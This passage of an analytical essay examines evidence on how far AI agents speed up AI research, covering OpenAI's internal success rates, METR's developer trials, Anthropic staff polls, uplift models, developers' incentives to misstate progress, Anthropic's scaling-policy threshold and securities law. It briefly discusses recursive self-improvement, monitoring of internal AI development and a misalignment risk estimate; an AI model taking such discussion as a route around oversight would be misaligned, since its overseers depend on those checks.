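The September figures counted tasks as successes even when a person had intervened, which happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures count only tasks the agent completed alone, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. If people were still helping with half of the successes in October, agents would have succeeded at about 70% of the longer tasks when help was allowed, compared with 35% alone. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon can save a researcher most of the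 work, but an SC would have to do the coding without that help.

OpenAI also warned that changes in the tasks researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported. Success rates differ enough between kinds of work for this to be a real concern. In an extreme case, a team might at first use agents only for code to run trained models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring training runs later became 39% of its requests, the team's overall success rate would rise to 46% without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI also found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, and harder requests could make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was.

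### What researchers use the agents for

OpenAI's researchers have greatly increased their use of agents, which is some evidence that they find them worth using. In mid-August, the median researcher's daily use was worth just over $600 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October it was worth $2,400, twice the cost of an eight-hour workday at METR's rate of $150 an hour, and for the heaviest tenth of users it was worth $23,000 or more. These figures don't measure output, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices. According to iXBT, by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at peak times, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

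One of OpenAI's surveys comes close to the test for an automated coder (AC), which is whether a company would rather lose all its software engineers than its coding AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The survey wasn't a proper AC test, because research teams include people who do more than code and the choice was hypothetical. But if researchers' preferences are a reasonable guide, agents were already very valuable to OpenAI and still some way from an AC.

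When OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from, they still mostly credited people. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said his main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are recollections, and people may underrate a tool's contribution to an idea they think of as theirs. The answers suggest that agents were just beginning to contribute research ideas, the part of research that separates a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) from a superhuman coder (SC).

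### Naam's argument from the internal data

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's records contradict forecasts of very rapid progress. He cites the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between benchmark estimates and internal results described in the previous section, and says the original AI 2027 scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. He also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or the METR trend implied.

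He attributes the gap to benchmark designers' need for tasks that a program can mark, which favours clear-cut problems. He doesn't accuse the forecasters of carelessness, since they had no internal data. He also notes that the AI 2027 forecasters said benchmark times might differ substantially from real ones.

An SC could be near even if the gap is large. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as they recently have on METR's tasks, agents would need about 18 months to close a 33-fold gap. Forecasts may already include part of that delay. A forecaster who had allowed for a factor of ten, because experts work faster than the people METR times, would need to add only about six months. Naam points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so his case for much later dates depends mainly on whether the gap is growing.

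OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. METR's formula from the previous section has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness of the curve, and OpenAI gives two success rates for each month. Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 51 minutes | About 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
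| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI, although he used a different method. The 80% horizon barely grew in seven months, which supports his claim. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in the same period, only moderately slower than the trend on METR's tasks. Both results come from the same four percentages. The curve became shallower because the success rate rose proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

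The 80% horizon is closer than the 50% horizon to what an SC needs, since a coder that fails half the time would need constant checking. But it is less reliable here because it lies far below two hours, where the data begin. Vague requests and broken tools also distort it, though Naam says that uncertainty about his correction for them doesn't change his overall conclusions much. His evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do at work is strong. The evidence that real progress is much slower than benchmark progress covers only a few months at one company and depends on which success rate is used.

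Some people looking at internal data, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. Earlier in November, he argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic considerably, and that there was no clear obstacle to further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He and Naam could both be largely right about the present, because a company's models can improve faster than before while its agents still fail at most tasks that would take a person half a day.

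### How open the developers are

Naam considers OpenAI the most open of the three companies. Google published success rates by task length when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but only for one period, so they show no trend. He criticises Anthropic for publishing less detail and for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report on the company. He calls this irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress.

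OpenAI has also published data on how well its models predict text they haven't seen, a basic measure of progress in pretraining. Pachocki said the decision to publish had taken some thought because the data would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes Kokotajlo thanking the company and saying it had shared more than Anthropic had.

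Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to let outsiders check its claims. METR spent 11 weeks on its review inside the company, according to Infobae, and Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to its own employees'. OpenAI's monthly numbers are more useful than a redacted report for a reader who wants to redo the analysis, as Naam did. But nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that its classifier judges success correctly, and more detail from OpenAI wouldn't fix that.

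Common measures would make the companies' figures easier to compare. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of labour. That share would probably rise if AI were taking over the work. OpenAI's figure for daily spending per researcher is a step towards this measure, but it uses list prices and leaves out salaries.

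Company figures that sound alike can't currently be compared. Anthropic reports a 76% success rate on its most open-ended tasks, and OpenAI reports 35% on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by length. Each company also uses its own AI as the judge, and the figures are five months apart.

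## Reported and measured gains in programmers' speed

Measuring how much faster programmers work with AI requires an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without it. Programmers can guess, or researchers can time them on tasks with and without AI. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain.

### The trial of early 2025

In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 programmers on 246 tasks from large open-source projects that the programmers had worked on for five years on average. The programmers described each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it, so nobody could make AI look better by choosing different work or splitting one job into several.

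Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers' forecasts were a fairly good guide to which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about the effect of AI, probably because they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken otherwise. Screen recordings show that, with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one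 lost at least an hour on a task before throwing away the AI's changes and doing it by hand.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. Becker and colleagues warned that better models could reverse the result. The programmers' misjudgment of their speed still matters, because companies continue to rely on staff estimates. The programmers overstated their speed by a factor of 119/80, or about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff erred by the same factor, a reported fourfold gain would really be 2.7-fold, and a twelvefold gain would be eightfold. However, there is no reason to expect the error to stay the same size, and it could easily be larger for work that people would never have done by hand.

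### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new participants, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference, but METR thought both probably understated the benefit.

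METR's main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose he had one such task, along with 80 hours of other work on which AI made no difference. AI would cut his total from 100 hours to 82, a saving of 18%, but a trial that left out the long task would find no saving.

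A milder form of this problem probably affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalled not submitting important or daunting tasks because he feared having to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, which AI might have helped with more, because they were hard to describe in advance.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so people gave up less money by declining to take part. Some participants didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Timing the work had also become harder, because people often worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent takes an hour and needs ten minutes of the programmer's attention, it isn't obvious whether the programmer should report an hour or ten minutes.

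*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and people. It estimated speedups of 5 to 25%, depending on the assumptions, and 20% overall with values chosen to lean towards high speedups. Even that 20% is far below the multiples that programmers were reporting by then. These estimates are weak evidence about the heaviest users of AI, though, because those users were the least likely to be in the data.

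METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Any such trial takes more working hours as AI improves. If AI makes people four times as fast, ten tasks that take an hour each with AI will take 25 hours when half have to be done without it. An AI company racing its competitors has little reason to spend the extra time.

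### What staff report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed the value of their work. It asked this in several ways, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to replace them. On the version that asked about several dates, the median answer was that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Respondents expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027.

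The table sets these answers beside estimates from Anthropic's staff.

| Respondents | Period | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 technical workers | March 2025, looking back | Value of work | 1.3 times |
| The same | March 2026 | Value of work | 2 times |
| The same | March 2026 | Speed | 3 times |
| 130 Anthropic staff | March 2026, with Mythos Preview | Productivity | 4 times |
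| Anthropic staff | Mid-2026, with Mythos 5 | Productivity | About 6 times |
| Anthropic staff | October 2026, with an unreleased model | Productivity | About 12 times |

METR had several reasons to doubt the answers in its survey. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

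Anthropic's figure of 4 comes from a poll on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. In the documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and found it consistent with its own experience, though it has also acknowledged that people tend to overrate AI's help. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the question or said how long people had spent on it. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research guessed that the true figure was about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. A real fourfold gain would have cut its median estimate of the time until an automated coder (AC) arrives from four years to about 1.3.

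Anthropic has sometimes given such surveys a lot of weight. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. The company's other tests had mostly become too easy to settle the question. METR criticised the survey's size, its coarse questions and their framing.

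The October 2026 figure is the highest, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. It comes from informal Slack polls that METR saw during its review of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives an average of 12 among users of the company's most capable internal model, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae describes the figure as "up to" 12, which would make the typical answer lower. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because a gain for individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

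### The limit set by the rest of the job

A general formula covers cases like the earlier ten-week project, where faster coding left the other work unchanged. Let β be the share of working time that went to coding before AI, and let g be the number of times faster coding has become. A job that used to take one day now takes (1 − β) + β/g days, so the whole job goes faster by a factor of

speedup = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

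If coding took up half the job and becomes 30 times as fast, the speedup for the whole job is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/30), or about 1.94. If coding becomes instant, the last term disappears and the speedup is 2. In general, the limit is 1 / (1 − β), where β is the share of time originally spent coding, so it would be 4 for someone who used to spend three quarters of their time coding.

For AI to make the same job twelve times faster, everything it didn't help with would have to fit into one twelfth of the original time, or 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. That is hard to believe of people who still have meetings, read results and decide what to try next, though it isn't impossible, because AI also helps with writing and analysis.

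People can nevertheless correctly report a very large gain if they are thinking of the work they do now instead of the work they did before. For example, a researcher might have spent 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else before AI made coding ten times as fast. The old week's work now takes 2 + 20 = 22 hours instead of 40, so the speedup is about 1.8. But if the researcher still codes for 20 hours a week, the new week's work would have taken 200 + 20 = 220 hours without AI, so the speedup is 5.5.

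The value of the researcher's work has probably risen by a factor between 1.8 and 5.5, depending on how useful the extra code is. METR gives the example of an interactive data dashboard, which would have taken a long time to build by hand but adds little to the project. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's polls are thinking of their current tasks, which would make their answers too high as estimates of value.

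### More code and more releases

Studies of output don't rely on people's impressions. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that merged work roughly doubled. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%.

The gap between 180% and 30% is what one would expect if coding is only part of producing a release. Assuming that extra coding had no effect on the other steps, such as testing, even instant coding could raise releases by 30% only if coding had taken up at least 23% of the work.

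The amount of merged work, like the number of lines of code, can rise without any gain in productivity. When programmers in the 2025 trial could use AI, they wrote 47% more code for tasks they had forecast to be the same size, even though AI slowed them down. The difference in code wasn't statistically significant. Releases are a better measure because they are closer to what users receive, but they also vary in size and quality.

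### Kwa's inference from Anthropic's code

Kwa tried to get from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code to the productivity of its researchers. He estimates researcher uplift, which he defines so that a value of 2 means AI is as useful as having researchers do everything at twice their normal speed. If M is the rise in code output and β is again the share of time spent coding before AI, his simplest model gives

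researcher uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. The model's assumptions are that lines of code are as good and as concise as before, that AI helps only with code, and that researchers divide their time sensibly.

An uplift of 2.83 is above the limit of 2 for a job that is half coding, but that limit assumes a fixed mix of work, in which more code is useless without more of everything else. Kwa points out that with a fixed mix, researchers would never have wanted more than twice as much code, because they had only enough time to double the rest of their work. They produced eight times as much, so he concludes that extra code can replace some of the other work. For example, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

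Nobody knows how well code can replace other work, so Kwa tried a range of values for σ, the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0, the mix of work is fixed, and higher values mean that code replaces other work more easily. For values other than 1, the formula becomes

researcher uplift = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0 this is the formula for a fixed mix, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes g^β, which equals M^β because time spent on coding doesn't change. The table gives Kwa's results for an eightfold rise in code.

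| σ | How many times faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When output has risen about eightfold, the uplift is nearly the same whether code is a poor or a good replacement for other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor replacement, people will produce eight times as much only if coding has become extremely fast. If it is a good replacement, they will spend more of their time on it, so a smaller gain in speed is enough.

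Kwa's result is much more sensitive to his other assumptions. He chose β = 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The simple model gives an uplift of exactly 2 if coding took up a third of researchers' time, and about 1.7 if it took up a quarter. The eightfold figure also covers everyone who merges code at Anthropic, whether or not they do research.

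The lines of code may not be equivalent either. In the 2025 trial, among programmers who worked both with and without AI, code written with AI was somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long. Kwa doubts that this explains most of Anthropic's increase, because output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and has more than tripled since. Using a model in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, he estimated an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. When he also assumed that AI's code was 1.83 times as long as necessary, the range fell to 1.84 to 2.08.

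A harder objection is that people may not choose sensibly what to code. Kwa admits that writing code with AI is fun, and that his colleagues at METR produce plenty of barely useful code, such as a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks. He infers from the eightfold rise that the extra code must be fairly useful. Someone who already thinks research has bottlenecks could infer from the same rise that much of the extra code isn't worth writing, and the total number of lines can't show which inference is right.

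Modest versions of these objections change the conclusion. If Anthropic's code is 1.5 times as long as before, and half of what remains after adjusting for length is worthless, useful output has risen 2.7-fold and the uplift is about 1.6, close to Redwood Research's guess. But if AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's figure rises from 2.83 to 3.22. His central estimate of about 2.5 is reasonable, but anything from 1.5 to 3 would fit the evidence. A fourfold uplift is harder to defend, and the code figures don't support twelvefold as a measure of value.

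### What uplift can reveal about a superhuman coder

A superhuman coder (SC) would have to make coding itself extremely fast, but total uplift is a poor measure of coding speed. If coding is half of a fixed mix of work, making it 5 times as fast gives an uplift of 1.67, and making it 30 times as fast gives 1.94. No survey or trial so far could reliably distinguish those two figures. Similarly, Kwa's method gives nearly the same researcher uplift whether coding has become 4 or 23 times as fast. Kokotajlo expects a 20-fold speedup in coding when an automated coder (AC) arrives, so the eightfold rise in code can't show whether Anthropic has reached that point or is still far from it.

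A randomised trial with tasks fixed in advance comes closest to measuring the right thing, because it can time coding directly. Its result would still be an average, but an SC has to handle every kind of coding task in AI research. If AI did 90% of a company's coding work 100 times as fast and made no difference to the other 10%, the company's coding overall would be about nine times as fast, but it wouldn't have an SC.

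Such a trial would be more useful for ruling out an SC. If an AI company's engineers finished a fair sample of their coding tasks only three times as fast with its best internal model, that model would not be an SC, unless the engineers were spending most of the time writing instructions and making unnecessary checks. METR's two trials can't be used to judge current models, because METR published the results of the second on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally.

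## Why a developer may overstate or understate, and what the law requires

In the best-documented case so far, Anthropic publicly understated the speed of its own research. Readers tend to suspect developers of exaggerating, because the people who publish a developer's success rates and productivity figures usually own shares in the company.

### Reasons to claim more, and reasons to claim less

An impressive claim can be worth a lot of money to a developer. Suppose investors think a company is worth $1 trillion if AI progress stays ordinary and $5 trillion if the company is first to build a superhuman coder (SC). If they put the chance of the second outcome at 10%, they will value the company at $1.4 trillion. At 20%, they will value it at $1.8 trillion. An announcement that raises their estimate from 10% to 20% adds $400 billion, and they may have no way to check the claim for years.

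Anthropic had a motive of this kind in the autumn of 2026. It was planning a public share offering in November that could be the largest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Claims about coding also help with sales and hiring. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents, so a figure for how much their own engineers rely on those agents is also an advertisement. Researchers like to work where the best models are, especially if part of their pay is in shares.

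A developer can also gain by claiming less. If its safety policy requires expensive precautions once AI speeds up research by a certain amount, a lower estimate postpones the expense. It may also keep competitors from learning how well automated research works, which would help them decide how much compute to devote to it.

Regulation can lead a company to understate or overstate its progress. Rapid progress gives legislators a reason to act, so a company that wants to avoid regulation may understate it. But Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, and evidence of rapid progress supports his case.

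### Bias without any intent to mislead

Someone who expects AI to transform the world soon is more likely to apply for a job at an AI company than someone who doesn't. If half of all qualified engineers expect a superhuman coder (SC) by 2028, and they are three times as likely to apply as the other half, then three quarters of applicants will expect one by 2028 before they have seen any internal data. Employees who change their minds are also more likely to leave. A survey of the remaining staff can therefore produce optimistic forecasts even if every respondent is honest.

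Insiders' beliefs are still useful evidence, because insiders also know more. The blogger Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings at Anthropic surprised so many people, since those with access to the labs' information had long been warning that progress was very fast. He notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These outsiders probably underestimated the speedup. In their failed predictions, the developers made the opposite mistake, mostly about how quickly the wider economy would change.

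Scientific caution can also lead to understatement. A researcher who can't establish the exact size of an effect may report only the part that seems safe. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Such a statement can be true and still leave readers with too low a number if they forget the "at least".

### Why a factor of 2 matters at Anthropic

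Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary document that sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models become more dangerous. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic describes, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". A company at this threshold makes two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. METR calls it an early warning threshold. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. Both precautions are expensive and would probably slow some researchers down.

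The threshold is about acceleration rather than uplift, so Kwa's estimate that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers doesn't show that the company has crossed it. Neither does the twelvefold gain that staff reported in Slack polls.

It also matters whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part that AI caused. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. If AI is responsible for 8 of the 10 extra points, the pace has doubled, but AI alone would have raised it to only 1.8 times the old rate. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose to count only the part that AI caused.

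Crossing the threshold wouldn't force Anthropic to stop work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the current policy as a plan that the company can change at any time. He thinks its most important parts are risk reports due every three to six months, a published roadmap for safety work, and points at which the chief executive, the board and others can veto a big advance in capabilities.

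Anthropic has changed its commitments before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the first RSP, in 2023, promised to define the fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. When Claude Opus 4 was released under third-level protections in May 2025, the policy contained thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised. A company that can rewrite its policy has less need to misreport its position, but people notice and criticise rewrites, and hardly anyone outside the company can check an estimate of 1.9.

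### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report of the year in August, covering the models it had on 15 July. The report disclosed several things that a company determined to look safe might have left out. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that Anthropic revealed an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it didn't plan to release. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the company had disclosed a lot of alarming information it could have withheld.

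The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and that the company was less confident of this than before.

The private version, which METR also read, was closer to a toss-up on whether the acceleration exceeded 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

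The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. On an index that used to rise by 10 points a year, 1.97 times that pace is 19.7 points a year and twice that pace is 20, a gap of 0.15 points after six months. The public sentence was literally correct on that indicator, because 1.97 is below 2, but it gave a plain "not yet" when the estimate could easily have fallen on either side of 2.

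METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". According to KSL, METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of METR's companion report and the RSP. The companion report put the acceleration at about twofold by October, which is after the period the August report covers.

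METR and Anthropic, in its private writing, reached almost the same conclusion about July: both thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. The main discrepancy is between the two versions of Anthropic's report. This makes the case for understatement unusually strong, because it doesn't depend on whether METR's estimates are right.

The case for deliberate deception is much weaker. Anthropic gave METR the private version, let it interview staff, and allowed it to publish the conclusion that the public version was too low. The company also had a reason, at least in private, to think its central estimate was too high. More likely, somebody had to decide whether an uncertain number was above or below a threshold, chose the answer that required less of the company, and left out how close it was.

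The correction took a long time. METR published its review 16 weeks after the date the August report covers. If time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's latest results suggest, they would have doubled during those 16 weeks.

A risk report can also be accurate but miss recent progress because it doesn't cover the newest models. METR (2026) points out that Anthropic's February report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it didn't apply to Mythos Preview, which was the strongest model staff were using by the end of that month.

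### Anthropic's answer

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the RSP, within weeks.

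Most of McCandlish's defence concerned the redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

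This is a reasonable argument for hiding how Anthropic speeds up its research, but a poor one for the wording of the August report, because saying that the speedup might already exceed 2 reveals no methods. Saying so might have encouraged competitors to invest more in automated research, but Anthropic let METR publish much the same conclusion less than three months later. McCandlish's statement doesn't explain why the public and private versions differed.

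METR has its own incentives to be lenient with Anthropic. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, and it needs their cooperation for future reviews. Its criticism is therefore more credible than its agreement that the risks were low.

Automatically discounting developers' claims would have led to a worse estimate in this case. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it published the August report, so a reader who considered only the fundraising motive would have expected it to exaggerate. But lowering "not yet by a factor of 2" to 1.5 would have moved that reader further from METR's figure.

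### What a statement to investors commits a company to

American securities law punishes both kinds of misstatement. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted under a 1934 law, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead by leaving out something material. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule covers listed companies and private ones such as OpenAI, which has raised tens of billions of dollars from private investors.

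The Supreme Court's leading case on materiality, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), was about a company that had understated its prospects. Basic was discussing a merger but denied it three times. Shareholders who had sold at the lower price sued. The court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. A superhuman coder (SC) would matter so much that even a modest chance of having one soon could be material.

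Basic could lawfully have said nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A developer with a remarkable internal model can therefore decline to comment. But if it says its models are nowhere near replacing its engineers, the statement has to be honest.

An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. That is hard to show for figures such as a fourfold gain in productivity, which staff may sincerely believe. Opinions have further protection, but under *Omnicare* (2015) a sincere opinion can still mislead if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. "We believe we are below a factor of 2" might fail that test if the company also thought it plausible that it was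 above 2. However, the ruling concerned offering documents, and Anthropic made its August statement in a safety report.

### Share offerings and the safe harbour

The rules become stricter when a company sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, which contains the prospectus that investors receive. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed one. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue if the registration statement misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

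A company that repeats a claim such as "Claude wrote more than 80% of our merged code" in a prospectus is liable if the figure is materially wrong, even if the mistake was honest. Its directors and banks may be liable too unless they checked the claim with reasonable care. This makes a number in a prospectus more credible than the same number in an interview, though not a better measure of productivity.

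The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour that normally protects forward-looking statements, such as a forecast of future sales, in private lawsuits. A company isn't liable if the forecast came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't show that the company knew the forecast was false.

The 1995 act's safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, and it protects only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. OpenAI wasn't filing such reports when Altman announced its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, in 2025, so the safe harbour didn't cover the announcement. That didn't necessarily expose him to liability, because courts had already developed a similar doctrine, "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading.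 His remark that "we may totally fail at this goal" is the kind of warning that helps, although courts prefer warnings that name the actual obstacles.

Neither protection covers claims about the present, such as "we have an automated research intern," as opposed to forecasts, such as "we will have an automated researcher by 2028."

In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as something that could happen when it has already happened. A prospectus warning that AI "may" one day speed up AI research dramatically would be open to the same objection if the company's own data showed that this was already happening.

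### Enforcement against false claims about AI

The SEC has punished several companies for "AI washing", or making false claims about their use of AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers, when most orders still needed human help.

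The case of Nate, a private start-up with a shopping app, is closest to a developer's claim about automation. In April 2025 prosecutors and the SEC charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases without human help, when the automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines were completing the purchases.

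These cases were fairly easy to bring because investigators could count how often people did the work. A claim that AI has made researchers four times as productive is much harder to disprove, because nobody knows what they would have achieved without it. Enforcement probably deters developers from claiming capabilities their systems lack, but it is unlikely to stop them from choosing the most flattering of several defensible measures.

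### Which laws reach internal models

Securities law protects investors and mostly lets a company stay silent. Several newer laws require AI developers to report on safety, and some of these duties cover unreleased models.

Most of the duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of compute. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Transparency reports are more detailed and are public, but a developer must issue one only when it makes a new model available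 to others.

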